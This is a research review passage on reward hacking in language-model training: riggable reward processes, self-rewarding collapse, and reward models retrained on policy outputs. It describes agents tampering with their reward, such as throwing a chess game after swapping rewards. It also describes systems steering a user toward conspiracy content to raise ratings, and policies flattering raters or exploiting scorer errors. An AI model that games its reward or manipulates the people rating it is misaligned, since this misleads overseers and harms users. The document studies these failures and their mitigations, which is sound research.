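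Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

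Agents were also trained on a small grid with the two parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the best plan under the riggable process was to ask her before collecting the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the same reward function, but without asking, the agent could not make that function the official one.

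When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. It stayed undecided between the careers and took the money, which gave it an expected reward of 4.9 by its own calculation. Under the doctor function, the correct one, this behaviour earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

If the process that determines the reward is uninfluenceable, the agent gains nothing by trying to manipulate it. One way to achieve this is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write in the envelope itself. If it must instead maximise what the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, tampering gains it nothing. But developers must then decide in advance what counts as evidence about the reward.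 Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### How far the objection applies to language models

A frozen reward model is uninfluenceable during training, yet a policy can still exploit its errors. A refitted discriminator depends on the policy by design, which makes it riggable in the formal sense, but that dependence also lets it remove the reward for an overused feature. Unriggability and uninfluenceability therefore protect against a policy steering its reward, but not against the reward being wrong. Majority voting has neither property, since the policy's own answers determine its reward. Retraining on human labels lies in between. If raters were honest and the reward model could represent their preferences exactly, the policy's choice of responses would only affect how fast the reward model learned. In practice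 it also affects what the reward model learns, as the straight-line example showed.

Ordinary training of language models also differs from the setting that Armstrong and colleagues studied. The algorithm scores each response with the current scorer and gives the policy no credit for its effect on later scorers. A policy may shift its future reward as a side effect, but training does not directly favour doing so. This would change if the objective covered several rounds.

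Without the KL penalty, a policy in the discriminator example could get a perfect score every round if the scorer were always one round behind. It would use the feature in every response in one round and in none in the next, and the discriminator would always be fitted to the previous round's behaviour. A policy that used the feature in 20% of responses, as the demonstrations do, would score only 0.5. Wiliński and colleagues refit their discriminator on the current batch before scoring it, which reduces the gain from alternating.

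A policy can also influence the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to people whose preferences change through contact with the system. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, who does not want them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes his preferences so that he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him yields a net gain from the third step on.

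Freezing Bob's original preferences solves the problem only if they were good to begin with. If Bob already believed the theories when developers built the reward model, a system that maximised it would keep steering him towards them, even if he later changed his mind. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob would keep asking for the same content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it may do nothing useful.

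They also find that a short planning horizon does not fully protect against manipulation, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded within a single step. A language model can flatter a rater, sound more authoritative than it should or leave out awkward facts, all in one response. It is therefore less reassuring that ordinary training gives no credit for future effects. Frozen reward models have the same problem, since the labels used to train them may already reward flattery. New labels would help only if the raters had learned to notice it.

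### Planning for the policy's response

Another line of research treats the scorer's effect on the policy as part of the problem that the scorer must solve. In a bilevel formulation, the upper level chooses the reward model's parameters φ, and the lower level trains the policy against that reward:

minimise over φ: L(φ, π_φ), where π_φ is the best policy for the reward r_φ

Here L is the reward model's error in predicting preferences between responses from π_φ. If φ changes, the predictions change, and so do the responses on which L measures them. The full slope has a term for each effect:

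dL/dφ = ∂L/∂φ + (∂L/∂π) · (dπ_φ/dφ)

Ordinary retraining uses only the first term. It fits the reward model to the latest responses and ignores how the policy will change as a result. *PARL* (2023) introduced a framework that includes the second term and tested it on simulated robot control. *SAIL* (2024) adapted the idea to language models, arguing that most online RLHF methods ignore this dependence, which causes a mismatch in their reward data. Solving the full problem directly takes too much compute for a large model, so *SAIL* uses a reformulation that needs less. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) also accounts for this dependence to handle drift in the data.

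*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) puts RLHF in the same framework as Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. The reward model is the leader and the policy is the follower. Updating the reward model to account for the policy's reply in advance could, in principle, avoid the swings in the discriminator example, because it would rule out rewards that send the policy to the opposite extreme.

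The bilevel approach deals with the mismatch between the reward model's data and the policy's current responses, but not with raters whom the policy can influence, because it takes their preferences as given. The second term may also let the reward model lower its error without getting better at scoring. Some comparisons are easier to predict than others, so the reward model could steer the policy toward responses on which raters nearly always agree.

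## Does a reward computed from the policy stay sound over a long run?

A reward computed from the policy usually does not stay sound over a long run. He et al. trained a small language model on mathematics with five such rewards. Accuracy typically rose at first, sometimes as fast as with rewards based on known answers, and then fell while the computed reward kept rising. Careful tuning postponed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it. Training on few problems and delaying the reward also help the policy train longer before it collapses, although neither provides information about which answers are correct.

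### The majority-vote reward

He and colleagues build their theory on majority voting. At training step k, the policy samples N responses to a problem x, and each response y receives

r_k(x, y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the N, and 0 otherwise

The subscript k is there because a new vote is taken from the policy's answers at every step. The reward depends only on the final answer, so sound reasoning gets no reward if it leads to an answer with few votes.

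Suppose training found the best policy for one round of votes under a KL penalty of strength β. If a share p of the responses had ended in the majority answer, the new share would be

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / [ p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p ]

This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a frozen reward, applied to a reward with only two values. It multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged. With β = 1, the factor is 2.72. The table shows how a policy changes if it initially gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time, and other answers 25% of the time.

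| Ideal updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. If the 40% answer had been correct, the same three updates would have raised accuracy to 93%. Majority voting can therefore work about as well as known answers on problems where the model's most common answer is right.

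### The sharpening theorem

He et al. prove that repeating this procedure drives the initial majority answer's share to 100%, while the responses that end in that answer keep the same proportions to one another as before training. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

The theorem gives the rate of convergence as e^(−1/β), so with β = 1 each update should cut the combined share of all the other answers to 37% of its previous value. The proof supports that rate only for ideal updates, and even then only as a limit approached over many updates. In the table, the other answers fall from 60% to 36%, 17% and 7%, so the three updates leave 59%, 47% and 41% of the previous share. If each update moves the policy only a fraction η of the way to the ideal update's result, the factor instead approaches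 1 − η · (1 − e^(−1/β)), or about 0.94 for η = 0.1. Partial updates lead to the same policy, but at η = 0.1 the wrong answer needs nearly 40 of them to reach 93%, compared with three ideal updates.

The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the previous step's policy, so the penalty never accumulates across steps. If training measured it from the initial model, as ordinary RLHF does, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64% however long training ran, because this reward can never exceed 1. The log-probability reward in the previous section had no such ceiling and kept growing with the policy. In practice the penalty is far too weak to prevent the collapse. He et al. used none by default, and when they tried β = 0.005, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. A simpler explanation is that, at β = 0.005,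 the formula still multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰.

The assumption of a stable majority is reasonable for large votes. He and colleagues tested four mathematics problems with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answer stayed the same for all 50 steps, while its share grew from 7–15% to more than 98%. But their ordinary runs use eight responses per vote, and small votes are noisy. In the example above, the correct answer would win about 43% of the first votes if the other 25% of responses were scattered over many different answers.

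Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. They took one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem and redrew the other 15 members of the group 100 times. Each response earned a reward in some groups and a penalty in others. They reduce this noise by averaging each response's reward over many possible groups, but a wrong answer that usually wins the vote would still usually win. The theorem therefore describes a policy's average drift better than it predicts the outcome on any one problem, where a few early votes may decide between answers that are nearly tied.

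The full proof covers only majority voting. For most of the other self-computed rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument, in which more probable responses earn more reward and so become even more probable. They leave out self-certainty because a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty.

### Rise and fall in training

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with eight responses to each. They tested the policy on three mathematics competitions and averaged its accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

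He et al. found that early in training, majority-vote rewards matched or beat rewards based on known answers on all three competitions. Later, the average vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the vote less often gave a response the same reward as the known answer would have.

They then varied four settings to see whether better engineering would help. Larger votes brought on the collapse sooner. Policies trained with 32 responses per vote collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data, or roughly 270 steps. A larger vote measures the policy's most common answer more accurately, but it makes the policy settle on that answer faster. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the text more random, kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak accuracy.

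The fastest collapse, within 20 steps, came when the policy updated after every problem in a batch of 64. He et al. attribute it to stale votes, since later updates in each batch rely on votes cast by an earlier version of the policy. But this setting also makes 64 updates per step instead of the default one, so 20 steps contain about 1,280 updates, and the policy may simply have reached the usual collapse in fewer steps.

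When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse. Their evidence is good for one small model trained on one dataset, but testing a few dozen settings can't rule out that a better one exists.

Freezing the votes did not prevent collapse in one extreme test. The policy voted once on 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates on the same set of old responses. The reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had kept training stable with labels fixed in advance, so the reuse of old responses probably caused much of the collapse here.

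Training on single problems helps explain these curves. He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, rewarding high average log-probability. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the most likely answer stayed the same, and training only made that answer more likely.

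How long the reward stays sound also depends on the starting model. The majority vote's agreement with the known answers fell almost to zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which developers had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, it stayed above 80% throughout. Among the seven models that He et al. tested, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with known answers, so they suggest using the step at which a model collapses to predict that gain.

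### How the policies failed

The five rewards did not all fail in the same way.

| Reward | What raises it | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | More responses with the same final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities further from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A higher probability for the whole response | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Less uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
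| Trajectory-level entropy | A higher average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The last three failures resemble those Zhao and colleagues had seen with rewards other than self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response strongly favors short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35, and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but lets the policy raise its score by repeating predictable text.

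Self-certainty was the most robust of the five rewards. Changing the size of the vote or the mini-batch hardly affected it, and it was the only reward for which a KL penalty prevented collapse. However, it improved the policy least.

Self-certainty did much worse on programming. Jin and colleagues compared it with three other confidence rewards, and all four made the policy's responses shrink, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Responses from a policy trained with test cases were still about 5,300 tokens long. The best of the four rewards briefly reached 16.6% accuracy, at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for training with test cases. Self-certainty ended lowest, at 9.3% by step 200. All four scores are averages over the response, so shortening it does not automatically raise them. The policy probably raised the average by cutting out its exploratory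 reasoning, where it is least certain of the next token.

This result weakens the claim by He and colleagues that the starting model determines when collapse happens. Jin and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that had stayed stable under majority voting on mathematics. It collapsed within 100 steps when trained with a different reward, on a different subject, and with twice as many responses per problem.

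The damage can be hard to undo. Jin and colleagues switched some of the policies to test-case rewards for 40 more steps. A policy trained on self-certainty for 50 steps recovered to 15.1%, about as good as training with test cases from the start, but one trained on it for 105 steps reached only 12.0%. A self-computed reward may therefore be useful as a warm-up if developers stop using it early enough.

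A model that collapses on mathematics can keep much of its ability on other tasks, depending on the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after it collapsed. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 2.8% whether the reward was majority voting or self-certainty. But the majority-vote policy scored about the same as before on CRUX, which tests predicting program outputs (53.0% before and 52.8% after), and on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge (51.1% and 50.2%). The self-certainty policy fell from 50.1% to 8.1% on CRUX and from 48.8% to 29.7% on MMLU-Pro.

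In one example, a policy trained by majority voting works through a fraction correctly and reaches 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. It had learned that final answers earn the reward when they agree, and its reasoning had barely changed. The self-certainty policy had learned to write repetitive text, which harms answers of every kind.

A policy can sometimes judge its own work more reliably. An experiment by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote a solution and then, using a separate prompt, checked whether it was valid. Around step 200 the checks became less accurate as the policy learned to write invalid solutions that passed them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the policy could be better at judging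 than at solving. The method depended on how well the model followed instructions, and the base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

### Why small training sets hold out longer

He et al. trained the same model with a majority-voting reward on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the policy collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the policy never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

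Correct votes do not explain the difference. In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong, yet accuracy on two of the competitions improved. The model had learned wrong answers to its training problems, but it had also become more likely to give its most probable answer to other problems, and that answer was often right.

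He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half of what they measured with 512 problems. GRPO may contribute to this, because once all eight responses to a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem has no further effect on training. A set of 32 problems reaches that point quickly because each problem comes up at every step.

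Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of how problems affect one another. Each problem in the model has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + for problem i are

z_i = u_i + λ · v

Here u_i is specific to one problem, v is shared by all the problems, and λ measures how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v could be a general preference for short answers or for the number 0.

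With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, so the individual problems settle on an answer at a speed proportional to 1/N. All of the problems push on v, so a shared drift grows at a rate proportional to λ², whatever N is. Suppose chance moves v slightly toward +. A few more votes now go to +, and these votes push v further the same way. This continues only while the problems are undecided, which in the simplest version means that the favoured answer has a probability below about 79%. Adding problems keeps each one undecided for longer and so gives the drift more time to take over. The critical number of problems is roughly

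N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the drift, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and favoured answers starting at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. In runs well above it, every problem ended with the same answer. The threshold happens to resemble the one He and colleagues found, but only because of the chosen λ; doubling λ would cut it to less than a quarter.

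Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. One version of the network could not shift all its answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory did not reliably predict which networks were safe. Its best predictions, made before training, were right in 71% of cases, and a network that was almost perfectly safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

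Ding then added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Developers who watch only for identical answers could miss this kind of collapse.

Using a small training set does not always prevent collapse. Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of a programming test without using the solutions. The policy lasted longer than it did on the larger training set, but its responses shrank sharply around step 70, and accuracy under self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%. In a study by He and colleagues, training in the same way on 40 competition problems did not cause collapse. The two studies do not conflict, because 279 lies between the training set sizes that He and colleagues found stable and unstable.

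### Why Intuitor's run stayed stable

Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with online self-certainty as the reward, but later studies found decline or collapse with the same reward. The runs differed in several ways.

| Study | Model | Training problems | Steps | Responses per step | Result with self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (Intuitor) | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500, mathematics | 58 | 896 | Kept its early gain |
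| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | The same 7,500 | 170–220 | 1,024 | Collapsed |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000, mathematics | About 270 | 512 | Declined slowly |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6,753, programming | 200 | 1,024 | Responses shrank by step 100 |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because they share a model and a training set. Intuitor's main run went through the problems once, while Zhang and colleagues went through them about three or four times. Their self-certainty policy reached 64.2% on MATH500 before it collapsed, slightly above Intuitor's 61.2%, so the early gains were similar. Neither the model nor the data can explain why only one run collapsed. Intuitor most likely stayed stable because its run ended early enough.

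The learning rate may also have contributed. Zhang et al. used 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same rate as Intuitor's own 7-billion-parameter run, which rose and then fell. He et al. used a third of that rate and saw only a slow decline. They also found that a KL penalty kept self-certainty from collapsing, but the runs by Zhang et al. collapsed despite a small penalty. It seems that a low learning rate and a KL penalty can prolong the stable period, by an amount that depends on the other settings.

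### Delaying the reward

When the current policy votes on its own responses, an error is rewarded as soon as most of the responses share it. Zhang and colleagues break this feedback loop with Co-rewarding-II, which lets an older version of the policy vote instead. The policy and this slowly updated teacher each generate eight responses to every problem, and GRPO rewards the policy's responses that match the teacher's most common answer. The teacher is also the reference model for the KL penalty, so the method needs no extra network, but the teacher does have to generate its own responses.

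The teacher's weights are the running average described earlier, and α is the share of its own weights that the teacher keeps at each step. With α at 0.99, a change in the policy takes 100 steps on average to reach the teacher. Zhang and colleagues start at 0.99 and raise α toward 0.9999 along a cosine curve, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. Under this schedule, the original model still makes up about 23% of the teacher after a 300-step run and about 37% after a 200-step run. In the last 50 steps of the longer run, the policy contributes less than 0.07% of the teacher's weights per step, so the teacher barely changes.

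The delay should work best against sudden shortcuts. Suppose the policy starts answering 0 to every problem. Ten steps later, the changed policy contributes only about 10% to the teacher's weights, so the teacher's majority vote probably still favors the old answers. Answering 0 earns nothing on most problems, and training pushes the policy back. If the votes came from the policy itself, the shortcut would earn the full reward immediately.

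The delay helps little on a problem the model gets wrong from the start. In the earlier example, if the teacher gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35% of the time, a vote over its answers would usually pick the wrong one too. The labels can improve only if training on other problems makes the policy better at this one and that improvement then carries over to the teacher.

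Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a teacher, Co-rewarding-I, in which another language model rewrites each question. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to one becomes the label for the other. Training remained stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000. Rewording may have given less protection than the delay because a policy that answers 0 to every question still matches its labels, however the questions are worded.

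### Frozen, slow and immediate votes

The table gives the percentage correct on three mathematics tests after training on DAPO-14k. The frozen teacher is the original model, and AMC is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| | Known answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 |
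| | Self-certainty | 82.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 |
| | Current policy's vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| | Frozen teacher's vote | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 |
| | Slow-moving teacher's vote | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None (before training) | 39.2 | 65.7 | 10.5 |
| | Known answers | 49.4 | 78.2 | 25.9 |
| | Self-certainty | 42.4 | 74.7 | 17.3 |
| | Current policy's vote | 42.8 | 71.0 | 17.6 |
| | Frozen teacher's vote | 45.0 | 76.7 | 17.9 |
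| | Slow-moving teacher's vote | 49.8 | 78.6 | 19.7 |

The slow-moving teacher beat the frozen one on every test in the table, by 1.8 to 5.6 points. Label accuracy helps explain why. The frozen teacher's labels stayed about equally accurate throughout, at around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base, while the slow-moving teacher's labels became steadily more accurate. The accuracy of the current policy's votes rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. A frozen teacher therefore avoids the collapse, but its labels don't improve as the policy does. Votes from the current policy reflect its shortcuts as quickly as its progress.

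The table understates a teacher's advantage over the immediate vote, at least if the other results, like those for Qwen3-4B-Base, come from checkpoints saved before any collapse. For that model, Zhang and colleagues report the scores of the self-certainty and immediate-vote policies from before they collapsed. The immediate vote scored 73.4% on MATH500 before collapsing and 2.8% afterwards, compared with 77.8% for the slow-moving teacher. Someone without known answers to test the policy against might not notice the collapse in time to save the earlier checkpoint.

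For the 8-billion-parameter model, training with known answers gave clearly higher scores than the slow-moving teacher on the harder tests, by 6.0 points on MATH500 and 7.4 on AMC. Self-certainty also scored higher than the teacher on MATH500. The teacher's best result, 94.0% on GSM8K, exceeds the score with known answers, but GSM8K is the easiest of the three tests. Much of the gain there probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, since the untrained model scored only 27.8% on GSM8K but 72.4% on the harder MATH500.

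Some abilities declined during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.8% to 37.5% with the slow-moving teacher and to 43.4% with the immediate vote. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 8.3% with the slow-moving teacher and 15.5% with the immediate vote. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at following instructions with every reward, including the one based on known answers. When it was trained on DAPO-14k, its instruction-following score fell from 57.3% to 51.9% with the slow-moving teacher and to 54.1% with the immediate vote.

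The teacher runs lasted at most 330 steps. Under the same settings the immediate vote often collapsed well before that, so the teacher clearly helps. But He and colleagues kept an immediate vote going for about 1,000 steps at a lower learning rate, and it still collapsed. If the policy keeps giving a wrong answer for long enough, a moving average of its weights will eventually give that answer too, unless the average has almost stopped updating. Much longer runs are needed to find out whether a slow-moving teacher prevents the collapse or only postpones it, preferably with α held constant so that the teacher never freezes.

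## Does retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs prevent exploitation?

Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs usually reduces exploitation, but no experiment has shown that it eliminates it. In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, retraining between rounds avoided the collapse that a frozen reward model caused, though some exploitation remained after four rounds. Other methods retrain the reward model during the run, without human labellers. The evidence for these methods is strongest when a program checks the policy's answers. When the reward model supplies its own labels, retraining has sometimes made the policy worse.

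### The retraining loop and its three choices

In each round of Wolf and colleagues' version of iterated RLHF, the latest policy generates two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a labeller picks the better response in each pair. The policy then trains against a new reward model fitted to these choices.

From the second round on, developers have three choices to make:

- Which comparisons to keep. The reward model can train on only the newest 1,000, on everything collected so far, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds.
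- How to combine the reward models. The policy can train against the newest one, against the average or the lowest of the scores from all of them, or against one model whose weights are the average of theirs.
- Where to restart the policy. It can return to the original model, carry on from the latest policy, or start somewhere between the two.

For the last option, Wolf and colleagues mix the weights of two models:

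new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · latest policy

With η = 0 the policy always returns to the original model, and with η = 1 it carries on from where it stopped.

Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million, and used a gold model with 7 billion in place of human labellers. They ran four rounds of 6,000 training steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. They set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty therefore did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

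### What four rounds of retraining achieved

The first round, ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model, serves as the baseline. Its gold score dropped below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on.

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, that reward model was training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data also makes a frozen reward model harder to exploit. The reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or on a sample of 1,000, are a fairer comparison with the baseline. They also avoided the collapse, so labels on the newer policies' responses must have helped.

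It is harder to say why keeping all the data was better still. To find out, one could train one reward model on 4,000 comparisons spread over four rounds and another on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, but Wolf and colleagues do not report that experiment.

They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because a reward model can be right on average and still overrate a few responses that training then favours. They rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and measured how much the distributions differed. In every round, the difference began to grow again once the policy had moved past the kind of responses in that round's training data. It grew fastest in the first round. Retraining the reward model thus lets the policy move further before exploitation begins, but the policy can still move beyond the new data.

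The gains flattened after three rounds for most configurations, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds in all of them. Combining reward models did not reliably replace combining data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the comparisons.

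### Why an exploited policy is hard to repair

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that started from a mixture of weights improved steadily on average, but the seeds with the worst overoptimisation did not recover.

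According to Wolf and colleagues, continuing to train the same policy fails because its responses have lost variety. A better reward model can only reinforce responses that the policy still produces. Restarting from the original model restores the variety but discards whatever the policy had properly learned.

Gao and colleagues' estimate of the gain from repeated rounds assumes that each round continues training the policy from the previous one, which was the least successful option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. However, Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, long enough for some policies to overoptimise before the reward model was next retrained. Continuing with the same policy might work better if each round stopped before the gold score peaked. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for policies that are not reset to the original model.

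Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so the convergence proof in *Performative Prediction* does not apply.

Retraining probably works better in the simulation than it would in real use, because the gold model's labels contain none of the systematic errors that human raters make. All the models are also very small by current standards.

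### Fresh labels from an answer checker

Rounds of this length give the policy thousands of steps to find the reward model's errors. Retraining the reward model at every step would leave much less time, but human labellers could not label outputs that quickly. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labellers with a program that compares mathematical answers with known solutions.

The program itself could serve as the reward, but it rejects many correct answers written in an unexpected format. In a set of labelled responses, it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct ones, along with 15 incorrect ones. Hong and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response is correct, given the question and the known answer. This model handles more formats, but a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

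At each step, the policy answers every problem 16 times and trains on the reward model's scores using GRPO. Cooper then builds a new training pair for the reward model from each problem:

1. It picks at random one of the policy's responses that the program accepts.
2. A second language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. The program checks the rewritten response, and the second model tries again if the program accepts it.

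The reward model learns to score the original response above the rewritten one. If the program accepts none of the 16 responses, Cooper skips the problem.

The program's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances, which makes the third step less sound than it looks. Of the 738 labelled responses it rejected, 204 were correct. The error rate in Cooper's pairs is probably much lower, because the second model deliberately introduces a mistake.

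The reward model never trains directly on the policy's exploits. Every negative example is a rewritten correct response, so a wrong response that the reward model scores highly cannot become a negative example. The updates may instead work by repeatedly training the reward model to compare the final answer with the known answer, which would make many different exploits less effective. Hong and colleagues do not test this explanation.

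The comparison with a frozen scorer is well matched because both runs start from the same reward model and only one updates it. The table gives the average percentage correct on five mathematics tests.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Answer-checking program | 57.5 | 42.2 |
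| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These averages are calculated from the individual test scores. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91 for the frozen reward model with the Qwen policy, but this does not match the five scores beside it.

With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on MATH500 collapsed around step 120. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is strong evidence that updating a reward model during training can stop a severe exploit.

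The table also shows that rewarding the policy directly with the program's verdicts did almost as well as Cooper, within about half a point for both models, so much of the benefit came from the outside anchor. Where such a program exists, it may be safest not to use a frozen reward model. Cooper's approach would be more valuable where a program can confirm a few good responses but can't judge most of them.

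The experiment also suggests that developers cannot tell from benchmark accuracy alone whether a policy will exploit a reward model. The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on a standard benchmark of labelled responses before training, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout, yet the policy badly exploited one of them. The benchmark's responses came from other models, which had not been trained to raise this reward model's scores.

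### Rewards for individual steps

A program that checks answers can also support process rewards, which score the individual steps of a response. Training can then reinforce a good step even when the final answer is wrong. Process rewards normally need a label for every step, which makes frequent retraining very expensive.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this cost with a method called PRIME, based on a technique from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is itself a language model, and its reward for each token is

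token reward = c · log [ p_scorer(token) / p_ref(token) ]

where p_ref is the probability under a reference model and c is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. If the scorer considers a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the token earns about 0.035. The scorer trains on whole responses: the sum of a response's token rewards should predict whether the program accepts it. Training therefore only needs labels for outcomes, and the program supplies these for every new batch. The policy's reward combines the token rewards with the program's own verdict.

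To test the value of updating, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 responses from other models, then used it in two runs. They kept it frozen in one and updated it at every step in the other. In both runs, they measured how often the reward model rated a correct response above an incorrect one. The frozen model was accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better both in training and on the tests.

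The two runs started from the same scorer, so this control is also matched. Both policies also received the program's reward throughout, which may explain why the frozen run only fell behind, whereas the one in Cooper collapsed. Cui and colleagues show one curve for each arrangement and no repeats with other seeds.

More surprisingly, a third run outperformed both runs that used the specially trained scorer. Its scorer began as a copy of the policy's starting model, with no training on labelled responses, and was updated during the run. Cui and colleagues suggest that the policy and scorer are better matched when they start from the same model. If so, a large set of labels on other models' responses helped less than a steady supply of labels on the policy's own. This agrees with Ackermann and colleagues' argument that more labels on old responses cannot always replace labels on new ones.

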